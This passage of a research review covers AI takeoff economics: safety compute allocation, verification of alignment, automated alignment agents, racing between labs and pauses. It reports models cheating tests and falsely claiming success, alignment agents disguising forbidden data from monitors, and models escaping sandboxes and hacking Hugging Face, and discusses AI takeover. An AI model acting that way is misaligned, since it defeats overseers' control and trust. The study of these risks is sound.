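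The last column of the table also requires a value for the usual rate of learning. Gan assumes that learning removes 8.3% of later hazard per month, the rate that reproduces the AI Futures Project's 40% judgment.

In the formula, how fast a lab learns depends on the share of its compute that goes to safety, not on its total compute. Compute doubles every six months in Gan's scenario. After 18 months, a constant 5% share is therefore eight times as much compute, but the lab learns no faster. Capability research in the same model does speed up as compute grows. If safety research did too, the formula would understate what a lab could learn late in the takeoff.

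Diminishing returns also set a minimum time for making a dangerous model safe. In one of Gan's scenarios, the government limits the total hazard to about 5% a month. The final model would be 57 times too dangerous without any safety knowledge, so the lab has to halve the model's hazard almost six times. This takes at least 17.2 months, even if the lab uses every chip for safety research throughout. If safety research were half as productive as Gan assumes, the minimum would be 34 months. The scenario allows only 30 months, an 18-month takeoff plus a year's delay, so no division of compute could meet both the hazard limit and the time limit.

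### Who should give up the compute

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* starts with a lab that uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety and 45% for customers. To do more safety research, the lab has to take compute from one of the other two uses.

Taking compute for safety research from customers reduces their service during the takeoff but doesn't delay new models. Taking it from capability research does delay later models, and each percentage point taken postpones the end of the takeoff by about 0.11 months. The delay gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability, but it also exposes people to each level for longer. Under the paper's assumptions, the benefit of the extra research time outweighs the harm of longer exposure, and compute taken from capability research removes 25% more hazard than the same amount taken from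 customers. If safety research is less than about 16% as productive as assumed, taking compute from customers removes more hazard.

But delay also hurts customers, who wait longer for better models and for the chips that capability research will free up when the takeoff ends. The paper therefore compares how much hazard is removed by taking compute from customers and from capability research, for the same loss of service. If customers would receive 95% of the lab's compute after the takeoff, finishing late would deprive them of a lot of service, so the extra safety compute should come from customers. If they could use only 45%, capability research should give up some compute as well. The break-even point is 63.5%.

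That figure depends heavily on how quickly extra service loses value for customers, which the paper has to assume. Other plausible-looking assumptions put the break-even point from 36.5% to 239.9%. Since customers can't receive more than all the compute, a break-even point above 100% means capability research should always contribute.

The best source of extra safety compute also depends on how the lab divides its compute at the start. If capability research uses more than about 64%, slowing it is the better choice, however much compute customers could use later. By the paper's reading of Anthropic's accounts, paying customers accounted for at most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026. The remaining 73% or more is above the threshold, which suggests that extra safety compute should come from capability research. But that remainder includes free users and internal use, so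 the true research share could be below 64%. Outside estimates for OpenAI are also inconclusive, putting research and development at about three quarters of its compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025.

### When to spend it

If customers gave up services worth 11.5% of what they would have received during the takeoff, a lab could use the freed compute to raise the share it devotes to safety from 5% to 14.8% throughout. In the model, this lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. For the same loss of service, the lab could instead start with more than a third of its compute on safety and return to 5% by the halfway point in capability, which lowers the chance to 51%. If the risk at full speed were 25% instead of 75%, this second plan would lower it to 14%.

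Safety research done early protects people for longer than the same research done later. It also takes less away from customers, because early on the lab has fewer chips and weaker models to offer them.

Later spending could be better if safety research becomes much more productive as models improve. In the paper's model, a lab should shift compute from customers to safety over the takeoff only if safety research becomes at least 3.2 times as productive during that period. The AI Futures Project expects some gain, but nobody knows whether it would be that large. The case for early spending is also weaker if lessons from early models don't apply to later ones.

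### The safety tax

*Automated Alignment Researchers* (Anthropic, 2026) asks whether AI can help safety researchers as much as it helps people who build more capable models. If it can't, automation will make a given level of safety harder to achieve.

*AI safety tax dynamics* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) defines a "safety tax" as the amount that developers must invest in safety to stay safe. Progress in most technologies has little effect on people's ability to make that investment. Better solar panels, for example, don't help anyone do research or negotiate treaties. AI could help with both, so the order in which it learns to do different kinds of work affects how high the tax becomes.

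Suppose a lab needs one unit of safety work for every four units of capability work, and both cost the same. It must spend 20% of its research budget on safety. If AI then makes each dollar of capability research ten times as productive and each dollar of safety research only twice as productive, the share needed for safety rises to 56%. If AI instead makes safety research ten times as productive and capability research twice as productive, the share falls below 5%.

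Cotton-Barratt suspects that capability research will be easier to automate at first, because it has better measures of success. Good safety work may also require AI systems to reason well about questions that nobody can yet test, such as whether a design for a much stronger AI would be safe. He expects capability research to lose this advantage once AI systems are very advanced, because they could make such judgments or design better tests.

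### Why safety results are hard to check

*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute (2026), makes a more detailed argument about measurement. A lab that wants a model to program better can train it, score it on programming problems and adjust the training. But the lab can't give the model a real opportunity to seize power and see what happens. It has to infer how the model would behave from substitutes such as honesty tests, signals inside the network and experiments on weaker models.

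In one plan, people and one generation of AI gather evidence that the next generation has no hidden agenda. If the evidence looks good, the lab releases the new generation, which then helps to assess its successor. Each step seems manageable as long as the successor is only slightly more capable. But even if no AI sabotages the research, people and AI systems could make a mistake that neither notices, and the lab may then release a dangerous model that it believes is safe.

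Combining evidence from several experiments is difficult even when each one is sound. Suppose a dangerous model has a 10% chance of passing a safety test. If three such tests are independent, it has a 0.1% chance of passing all three. But if all three rely on the same mistaken assumption, such as that the model can't recognize a test, the chance could be close to 10%. An assessor who overlooked the shared assumption would then underestimate the risk about a hundredfold.

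Human research contains such errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect them to be harder to find in AI research. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Copies of the same model are likely to share blind spots, and they may produce far more research than people can read. Models already misreport their work when a task is too hard. On impossible programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples.

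Real incidents support the concern about relying on substitutes for the real thing. After cybersecurity incidents involving its models in 2026, Anthropic reported that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment as severe as the incidents showed. It has since added tests for the behaviour involved. Researchers in most sciences can correct their mistakes afterward, but safety researchers may not be able to if a mistake leads to the release of a model that people can't control.

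### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

Claude agents had already outperformed two human researchers on the problem of supervising a stronger model with a weaker one. In August 2026, Chen and colleagues tested whether similar agents could correct ten known faults in AI models, including deception, revealing private information, and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong).

For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results. A separate AI monitor checked the code. The agent then trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and an independent program scored it on three to five safety tests. The agents shared their results, so each could build on the others' work. They could not copy answers from a stronger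 model or train on test questions, and the experimenters rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

Anthropic reports that the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score. For all ten faults, the improvement carried over to a test the agents had never seen and to larger models, up to 4.7 times the original size. The models also behaved better in almost all simulated conversations designed to provoke the fault. However, the gains did not carry over when the agents optimised for only one test, so the results depend on people having several good tests for the same fault.

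Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours to devise a method for one of seven faults. The best AI method beat the best human one on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, compared with 20% for the human proposals.

Those two percentages exaggerate the difference. The 85% is an average of the best results from several runs, whereas the 20% is an average over all six human proposals. Against the best human proposal, Anthropic puts Claude's advantage on deception at only 20%. The human researchers also had to submit a method without testing it, while the agents could try about 150 and keep the best one. Some of the best method's lead is luck, because scores vary between runs. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a direct comparison. They see the agents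 as a cheap source of promising methods that people can refine. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, excluding the chips it uses for training, and the human researchers received $150 an hour.

The agents did about as well when they chose their own direction as when they started from a researcher's idea. But they mostly improved on published methods and often settled on the same one. For sycophancy, 98% of their proposals were to train the model on its own better answers. This worked well for familiar faults, but a problem that no existing method can solve may require a wider variety of approaches.

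In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 corrected an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its usual safety training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet found roughly 2,400 training examples that closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. This is encouraging for any plan where each generation of AI helps make the next one safe. However, Sonnet had optimised for the same kind of audit used for the final score, and the audit covered only the ten chosen faults. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

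The monitors found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents resubmitted the same model, hoping for a higher score by chance, but some tried to disguise forbidden training data. The cheating was easier to find because the agents often described their intentions in their written reasoning, which a more careful AI might not do.

This shows that AI can speed up safety research when people already know what is wrong and have good tests for it. The experiment provides little evidence about work without such tests, which is Bowkis and colleagues' main concern. The agents would have no score to improve for a fault that nobody has discovered yet.

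### Spillovers in both directions

Safety and capability research also help each other. A model that invents fewer facts and ignores instructions hidden in web pages is both safer and a better product. Software that searches for ways to improve safety scores could do the same for other scores.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* estimates how much these side effects matter to a regulator who must set a lab's compute shares in advance. Uncertainty about how well safety research works adds at most 0.15 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe if safety work does not advance capability, but it can add 5.9 points if safety work might do so. Customers lose less when safety work also improves the product, so a regulator who knew about the benefit could require more of it.

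Better models may help safety research more than safety research helps improve models. According to Gan, Dario Amodei argues that today's models have made safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. Chen and colleagues' agents, for example, depend on a very capable model. A lab that stopped improving its models would also stop improving the AI systems that could do its safety research. This is an argument for making some progress before slowing down, but it doesn't show how much is enough.

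### Where the danger may be greatest

Cotton-Barratt expects the safety tax to peak when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent. Before that, when AI is about as good as people at research and strategic planning, he thinks it would struggle to cause an existential catastrophe. It would need an independent base of power, or enough chips and secrecy to run a leading AI lab of its own. It might instead try to steer an existing lab from within, but the staff could watch for this and would still control the buildings and machines.

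He also expects the tax to be lower by the time AI is strongly superintelligent. Earlier systems would have worked out much of the general theory of supervising a more intelligent AI, and developers would have practised applying it. They might know how to build systems that are safe by design and need little supervision. People would also have a clearer shared understanding of which designs are dangerous, which would make it easier to agree on expensive precautions.

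In between, AI would be powerful enough to cause a catastrophe before that knowledge was complete. Automation would also be most uneven at this stage. A moderately superintelligent system might be far better than people at capability research and still be poor at safety research. Until AI surpasses people, no field can get very far ahead of the others. A strong superintelligence could probably automate every field, so developers could choose how to divide its effort.

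Cotton-Barratt says he is not very confident in this picture. In the discussion below his post, Will Aldred doubts that AI will be good enough at philosophy by the time it is strongly superintelligent, because models improve fastest on questions with clear right answers. Aldred puts the chance at 30% or 40%, even if the AI does what its developers intend. Cotton-Barratt replies that safety requires only the weaker skill of reasoning well about factual questions that people can't yet test. Developers could train this skill on simpler problems whose answers they know. Whether the skill would carry over to the real problem is the kind of question that Bowkis and colleagues consider hard to check.

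Gan's calculations count hazard only until AI surpasses human experts in every field, which is roughly where superintelligence begins. If Cotton-Barratt is right, much of the most dangerous period could come after that, so the calculations may stop too soon. The allocation paper finds that if the danger continues, a lab should still do more of its safety research early but reduce the safety share more slowly.

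## Leads between competitors

A lab that is three months ahead of its nearest rival may be slightly more capable or vastly more capable, depending on how fast it is improving. Suppose two labs are identical except that one started three months later. The follower always has the capability that the leader had three months ago, so the ratio between them is the leader's own growth over the past three months:

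$$\frac{A(t)}{A(t-3)}$$

This ratio shrinks towards 1 if growth is slowing, stays the same if growth is exponential, and increases if growth is accelerating. In Cunningham and colleagues' terms, these are the cases where the elasticities of the feedback loops sum to less than 1, exactly 1 or more than 1.

Take a sum of 1.5, so that *dA*/*dt* = *A*<sup>1.5</sup>. The solution is *A* = 4/*m*<sup>2</sup>, where *m* is the number of months left before the "blow-up date", when capability in the model becomes infinite. The follower has three more months to go, so the ratio is

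$$\left(\frac{m+3}{m}\right)^2$$

| Growth | Time | Leader's capability compared with the follower's |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing, *dA*/*dt* = *A*<sup>0.5</sup> | 6, 12 and 36 months after the leader starts | 4, 1.8 and 1.2 times |
| Exponential, doubling every three months | Any | 2 times |
| Accelerating, *dA*/*dt* = *A*<sup>1.5</sup> | 12, 3 and 1 months before the leader's blow-up date | 1.6, 4 and 16 times |

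A lead can also widen without self-sustaining acceleration. If efficiency doubles every eight months, a three-month lead gives a 1.3-fold advantage in efficiency. If full automation then makes research eight times as fast, efficiency doubles every month and the same lead gives an 8-fold advantage, even if research never speeds up again.

### What keeps a lead from widening

If both labs hit a ceiling at the level the leader reaches one month before its blow-up date, the leader is briefly 16 times as capable as the follower, but the follower catches up three months later. In practice, the labs won't be identical, and a follower with more chips could catch up sooner.

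Copying also limits a lead. If a rival can reproduce every discovery within two months, the leader can never be more than two months ahead. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson writes that he thinks even the graph in OpenAI's o1 announcement, which showed how performance rose with inference compute, made similar systems much easier to build. Theft may be faster still, because a thief who obtained a finished model would skip months of research and would need only the chips to run it. Daniel Kokotajlo told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that security experts at major AI labs assume the Chinese Communist Party has probably penetrated the labs already, though his account is second-hand.

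Open-weight models limit any lab's lead over the rest of the world, because every competitor can start from the best open model. According to Epoch AI, the best open models since January 2026 have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Cunningham and colleagues use a slope of 6.5 points per e-fold increase in effective training compute, which makes 8 points equivalent to about 3.4 times as much compute. Epoch AI earlier estimated the gap at three months and about 7 points, but the difference between the two estimates is too small to show that the gap is growing.

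The lag of open models is longer for some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026, when Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open model, and at about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

These figures compare released models, so they exclude any stronger ones that companies use only internally. Open developers could also stop publishing once their models became valuable enough. Even if the lag stayed constant, the gap in capability could widen. One month before the blow-up date in the accelerating example, a follower four months behind would have a twenty-fifth of the leader's capability.

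### A decisive advantage in a gradual takeoff

Bostrom calls a lead "decisive" if it is large enough to let its owner dominate the world completely. Many people associate such a lead with one AI improving explosively while everyone else makes no progress. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that a decisive lead could also arise in a soft takeoff, which he took to mean something like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times as fast.

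He claimed that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it was 30 years earlier. In naval warfare, for instance, iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If progress were 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of four months to three years would give the same advantage as a 30-year lead at the historical pace.

Kokotajlo argued, in response to an objection he had heard, that a single AI project wouldn't need to out-innovate everyone else combined to gain a decisive advantage. A leading project can use everything that others publish as well as its own secret discoveries, so it has more ideas to work with than any rival. He also expected spying and leaks to continue at a human pace while research sped up. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project, but still took four more years to build its own bomb.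 Based on historical analogy, he put the chance that one AI project would gain a decisive advantage, whether or not it used it, at 30% or more.

A few months later he noticed that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time, a mistake he explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. If a follower gains 100 ideas a year, a leader with 100 secret ideas is a year ahead. If shared research then raises everyone's pace to 1,000 ideas a year, the same secrets give the leader a lead of about five weeks.

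Kokotajlo compares the labs to two identical cars that enter a motorway ramp three seconds apart. If both labs keep all their discoveries secret, the distance between the cars grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, the effect is like a strong wind pushing both cars, and the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically.

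A lead is hardest to keep when progress is spread across many developers, which is part of what people mean by a soft takeoff. Kokotajlo still thought a company could gain a decisive advantage, for example if it did 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years.

### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

Davidson asks whether a country could gain a decisive advantage without attacking anyone, just by growing faster. He assumes that AI and robots make each economy's growth rate proportional to its size, which gives

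$$Y(t)=\frac{Y_0}{1-kY_0t}$$

where *Y* is output, *Y*<sub>0</sub> is its starting value and *k* is a constant. A smaller economy then follows the same path as a larger one but later, like the lab that started three months behind. Suppose one country has 60% of world output and everyone else forms a single bloc with 40%. When the larger economy is 90% of the way to its blow-up date its share is 86%, and at 99% of the way it is 98%.

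A country that starts with less than half of world output can't outgrow the rest of the world if the other countries trade with one another, because together they would grow faster. The United States has about 25% of world output. Davidson estimates that a rise in its share comparable to Britain's during the industrial revolution would bring it to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

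No country can currently make everything it needs, and advanced chips depend on suppliers in many countries. Cutting off trade might temporarily reduce everyone's output to a third of its previous level. Davidson thinks a leader might accept this loss if its economy would soon double every year or faster, or might avoid most of it by separating gradually.

He is less sure about copying. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would compete to sell their services abroad. If AI systems taught German workers to build advanced robots in German factories, much of the new technology would be in Germany from the start. He tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks this is most likely to happen if the United States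 and its allies extend their export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries.

A country with a temporary lead in technology could gain a permanent advantage by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth. If the country claimed most of the solar system while it was ahead, it would keep those resources after others had caught up in technology.

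Davidson thinks it is plausible but unlikely that a single company could outgrow the world. A company that began with $1 trillion of machinery would have to double that stock every month for nine months to overtake the roughly $400 trillion owned by everyone else. He had estimated a doubling time of about a year just after AI matches people, but now considers faster doubling more plausible.

### What a leader can do with its lead

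A lab that is three months ahead can stop for up to three months to test a dangerous system before its rival catches up. Accelerating growth can widen the gap in capability, but it doesn't lengthen this period. In the example with a sum of 1.5, if the leader stops for two months when it is one month from the blow-up date, the ratio of its capability to the follower's falls from 16 to 4.

A leader with a safe and very capable AI could also protect other people. Kokotajlo suggests that it might help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AI projects.

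But nobody could stop a leader with that much power from abusing it. Governments and companies have always needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to support a seizure of power. In his interview with Rodriguez, Kokotajlo says that whoever controls all the AIs won't need those people. He describes a future in which at most five companies each run millions of copies of their one to three best AI systems, so about ten "minds" decide almost everything. If these systems don't have the goals their developers intended, even the companies that own them won't be in control.

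Forethought recommends spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries and keeping the best AI available to many parties. That would make it harder for one group to seize power, but it could also lead more developers to compete, each with a reason to cut corners on safety.

### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) contains the best-known model of this problem. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

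A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its "enmity" towards the other teams. At *e* = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When *μ* is high, skill usually decides the race, so a team gains little by being reckless.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all *n* teams choose the same level of safety. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by *μ*, and each such win is worth *s* × *e* more to it than a rival's win. But it would have won one time in *n* anyway, and those wins are now more dangerous. The gain and the loss balance when

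$$s=\frac{\mu}{en}$$

or at full safety if this is more than 1. More teams and more enmity both reduce safety.

If every team knows every team's capabilities, safety depends on the leader's margin over the second-best team. The leader's safety level is that margin divided by enmity. If the margin is 0.3 and enmity is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6. To win, the second team would have to lower its own safety below 0.3, which would give it less than a 30% chance of success. Letting the leader win is worth 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3, to the second team, so it has no reason to try. If the margin were half as large, the leader's safety level would also be halved, to 0.3.

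The formulas give these chances of disaster when *μ* is 2:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More information makes disaster more likely, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to take risks, and two teams that learn they are nearly level both cut back on safety. In 2013 they thought real AI projects were close to the case with no information, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Companies can now compare their models on public benchmarks, so the last column is probably closer to their situation, although they may not know what their rivals haven't released yet.

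Full information is usually more dangerous than private information, but it can be safer when skill matters little and enmity is low. Extra teams usually add to the danger, but they can reduce it if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. With *μ*, the importance of skill, at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely wins against four others.

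In this very simple model, each team chooses its level of safety once, and no team can learn during the race or reach an agreement with the others. The percentages depend on an invented scale for skill, so only the direction in which they change is informative about real companies.

### The prize and the shared danger

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan models a race over speed instead of safety. Three labs each choose what share of their compute to spend on capability research throughout the takeoff, and all keep 5% for safety. A lab that finishes sooner receives its future profits sooner and has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, such as market leadership. With Gan's settings, a lab that finishes a year before two tied rivals wins the prize 55% of the time, compared with 33% if all three finish together.

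Speed also raises the risk of a catastrophe, which would ruin all three labs whichever one caused it. Each lab considers its own loss but ignores the equal losses of the other two, so it counts only a third of the damage its speed does to the group.

Gan asks how much one more month of delay must reduce the cumulative hazard before a lab will accept it. The answer for a racing lab is

$$Nr+\kappa(N-1)\pi$$

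Here *N* is the number of labs, *r* is the rate at which they discount future profits (0.25% a month), *κ* (kappa) is how strongly an earlier finish improves the odds of winning (0.075 per month), and *π* is the prize's share of what all the labs stand to gain (one half). The total is about 8.3% a month, of which the prize accounts for 7.5 percentage points. If one rule set the same research share for every lab, no lab could get ahead and the labs would together bear all the danger. They would then accept a month's delay in return for reducing the danger by only 0.25%.

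| Situation | Compute for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs, no reward for finishing first | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

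The 18 months and the 75% are the AI Futures Project's judgments. Gan also chose *κ* so that racing labs would spend half their compute on capability research, so the size of the prize's effect was not measured. If the full-speed risk is 25% instead, the common rule lowers it to about 4%.

The prize and the shared danger reinforce each other, so it is hard to say how much of the gap between racing and the common rule each one causes. If the labs raced for the prize but each took into account all the hazard it created, they would use 3.1% of their compute for research and the risk would be 33%. Gan removes the two causes in each order, averages the results, and attributes 65% of the gap to the prize. If the full-speed risk is 25%, the prize's share falls to 44%.

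The results for different numbers of labs assume that each new lab brings its own chips and that the total hazard at a given speed does not depend on the number of labs. If each new lab adds its own hazard instead, labs may slow down as rivals join, but total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one lab to five.

The calibration also fails for takeoffs shorter than about 13 months. In these takeoffs, each month at a dangerous level carries so much risk that a lab whose rivals spend half their compute on research would do better to race as fast as it can or to slow almost to a stop.

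If only one lab limits its research, the risk falls much less than under a rule for all three. When one lab cuts its research to 0.06% of compute, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. This reduction is 27% of the one from the common rule. A voluntary pledge by all three would not hold in this model, because each lab could gain by breaking it.

Complete openness would work as well as the common rule. If every lab published its capability findings at once, no lab could get ahead, and each would bear all the danger that its research added to the shared frontier. In practice labs publish late and keep some research secret, and foreign rivals could use whatever they did publish. Even a four-month head start, the current lag of open-weight models, would improve a lab's odds against a rival by about 35% at Gan's value of *κ*.

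In September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and outside audits. The accord sets no limit on speed, so Gan expects the labs to race as fast as before. If it led every lab to spend 25% of its compute on safety, racing labs would put the other 75% into capability research and the risk would fall to 54%. With the same safety spending and a common rule on research, the risk would be 4%. However, Gan's common rule serves only the labs' combined interests, and the calculation leaves out customers who would wait years longer for better AI and everyone outside the labs whom a catastrophe would harm.

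## Pauses and the growth of compute

A pause in AI development usually stops only part of the work. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company then halted some training for two weeks, while smaller training runs, other research and product work continued. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI halted reinforcement learning for models it meant to release and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

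In September a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI again suspended training of its most capable models. It then had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments, and some escaped through previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI fixed the problems and resumed training on October 1 after an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It had also barred internet access, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

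These pauses gave staff time for specific repairs, but in August OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The company also felt pressure to keep going. On the day it announced the first pause, its chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, spoke of "an incredible feeling of urgency" to make progress and to prepare for similar development elsewhere, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

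Neither pause lasted long enough for much hardware to accumulate. The world's stock of AI chips doubles about every seven months, so it grows by less than 5% in two weeks but would quadruple in 14 months. Amodei's proposal is to slow down for an extra year or two, and over two years the stock would grow 11-fold.

### Compute and software overhangs

If all labs stopped large training runs for 14 months, a lab that kept its share of the world's chips would have four times as many when the pause ended. If its researchers used small tests to keep improving algorithms 2.5-fold a year, those algorithms would be 2.9 times as efficient. The lab's first training run of the usual length would then use about 12 times as much effective compute as its last one before the pause. By the slope that Cunningham and colleagues use, this would raise its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 16 points,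 the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8.

The fourfold increase in chips is a compute overhang, and the 2.9-fold gain from better algorithms is a software overhang. If the pause also stopped companies from buying chips, only the software overhang would remain, and if it stopped algorithm research instead, only the compute overhang would.

An overhang can form even while chips are in use, because a lab can use them to serve customers during the pause and move them to research as soon as it ends. But the overhang may be smaller than in this example, because investors might pay for fewer chips if they knew that better models were a long way off. In Gan's models, compute grows at the same rate whatever the rules are, so they leave out this effect on investment.

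### How a pause could backfire

A forum post, *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*, argues that a pause could make the eventual takeoff faster. It measures capability as the sum of the logarithms of three quantities: the money invested in training, the computing power each dollar buys, and the capability each unit of computing yields (software). Each has a fixed amount of room to grow, which the post calls its overhang. The software overhang therefore includes improvements that nobody has discovered yet.

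Takeoff begins when capability reaches a fixed level, so if one source contributes less progress, the others must contribute more. Suppose takeoff requires ten orders of magnitude of progress, and software would normally supply five of them. If a pause in algorithm research holds software at three, money and hardware have to supply seven. When takeoff begins, the AI systems doing research then have two more orders of magnitude of software improvements left to find than they would have had without the pause. They can make these improvements quickly, whereas adding hardware requires factories and data centres.

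The number of AI researchers also matters. If a lab spends 100 times as much on training, it typically trains a model ten times as large on ten times as much data. To finish in the same time, it needs a supercomputer that can then run ten times as many copies of the model. The post assumes that ten times as many copies do about three times as much research.

It then compares a baseline with a case where investment uses up its room to grow three times as fast before takeoff.

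| Version of the model | Peak speed in the baseline | Peak speed with faster investment |
|---|---|---|
| Number of AI researchers has no effect | 25.5 powers of ten a year | 28 powers of ten a year |
| More AI researchers find improvements faster | 24 powers of ten a year | 52 powers of ten a year |

The software overhang contributes most to the speed, because it is the largest of the three and AI researchers use it up fastest. But leaving more of it unused raises the speed by only about a tenth. The speed doubles only if there are also more AI researchers to work through it.

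The post varies investment rather than simulating a pause, and argues that a pause in software research would have a similar effect. Its warning therefore applies to pauses that hold back algorithms while spending on training continues. By the same logic, limiting training compute but not algorithm research would make takeoff slower, because labs would have found more of the software improvements before takeoff began.

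The author calls the numbers illustrative and spent only 33 hours on the post. The model assumes that labs use up the overhangs about 100 times as fast once takeoff begins, and the author chose the earlier rate so that takeoff would start around 2040. The modeled effect of extra AI researchers may also be too large, since methods that let an AI think for longer make each AI researcher more expensive to run. As a check, the author raised investment in Davidson's 2023 takeoff simulation and found that takeoff sped up there too, but does not think this is enough to show that the model is right.

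One reader objects that the room for investment is growing as the world spends more on AI chips, so raising spending early gives that room less time to grow. Another points out that technical limits determine the speed of takeoff only if nobody controls it. The second objection is more serious, because the model calculates a maximum speed. If governments used a pause to agree on a slower takeoff, nobody would have to use the larger overhang.

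### Early and late pauses

In Gan's takeoff model, research speed rises with the square root of compute, so four times as many chips make research twice as fast. The table applies Gan's formula to a 14-month pause in a takeoff that would otherwise last 18 months, with chips doubling every seven months.

| Pause begins | Rest of the takeoff if the stock of chips is frozen during the pause | Rest of the takeoff if it keeps growing |
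|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 18 months | 10.9 months |
| Month 9 | 9 months | 5.0 months |
| Month 15 | 3 months | 1.6 months |

A 14-month pause at the start therefore delays the end of takeoff by only about seven months. A pause just before takeoff has the same effect on the length of takeoff, because the lab again begins with four times as many chips. But during that earlier pause, people would not yet have an AI that can automate the engineering work in safety research.

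Progressing faster after a pause can lower the risk in this model. In Gan's own scenario, compute doubles every six months. If safety research achieved nothing, a year's pause at the start would add 0.03 to the cumulative hazard while the lab waited. The lab would then have more compute and pass through the dangerous levels more quickly, which would subtract 0.20 from the hazard. The chance of catastrophe would fall by almost 5 percentage points. The same pause would raise the risk if it began after month 12.8, because the lab would be waiting with a more dangerous model. With a fixed stock of chips, a pause without useful safety research could only add exposure.

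This result depends on the assumption that each gain in capability is equally dangerous however quickly the lab makes it. If faster gains are more dangerous, the overhang could increase the risk instead.

A pause reduces the risk much more when safety research works. Gan considers a lab that pauses for a year at the start of takeoff and moves its capability-research compute to safety. If the lab then follows its original development schedule a year late, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 15%. Because its compute has quadrupled, the lab needs only an eighth of its chips to keep to that schedule, instead of half. If a similar pause begins six weeks into the takeoff, and the lab then goes back to using half of its much larger stock of chips for capability research, the risk is 20%.

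Late pauses achieve less, because the current model is already dangerous and little of the takeoff remains to benefit from new safety knowledge. Gan calculates, ignoring growth in compute, that pausing to do safety research stops lowering the risk after month 16.7.

In Gan's scenario, pausing at the start is best even if safety research becomes three times as productive over the takeoff, whereas the AI Futures Project prefers slowing down late. Waiting helps noticeably only if half of what researchers learn from the earliest models also stops being useful by the end. In that case, the best time to pause is month 9.2, but waiting until then lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 30% to 27%.

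### Limiting the danger or the delay

A government could promise to keep the monthly hazard below a ceiling. It could also promise that no level of capability will arrive more than a year late, so that a foreign rival can't catch up. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan asks when a government can keep both promises without knowing how productive safety research is.

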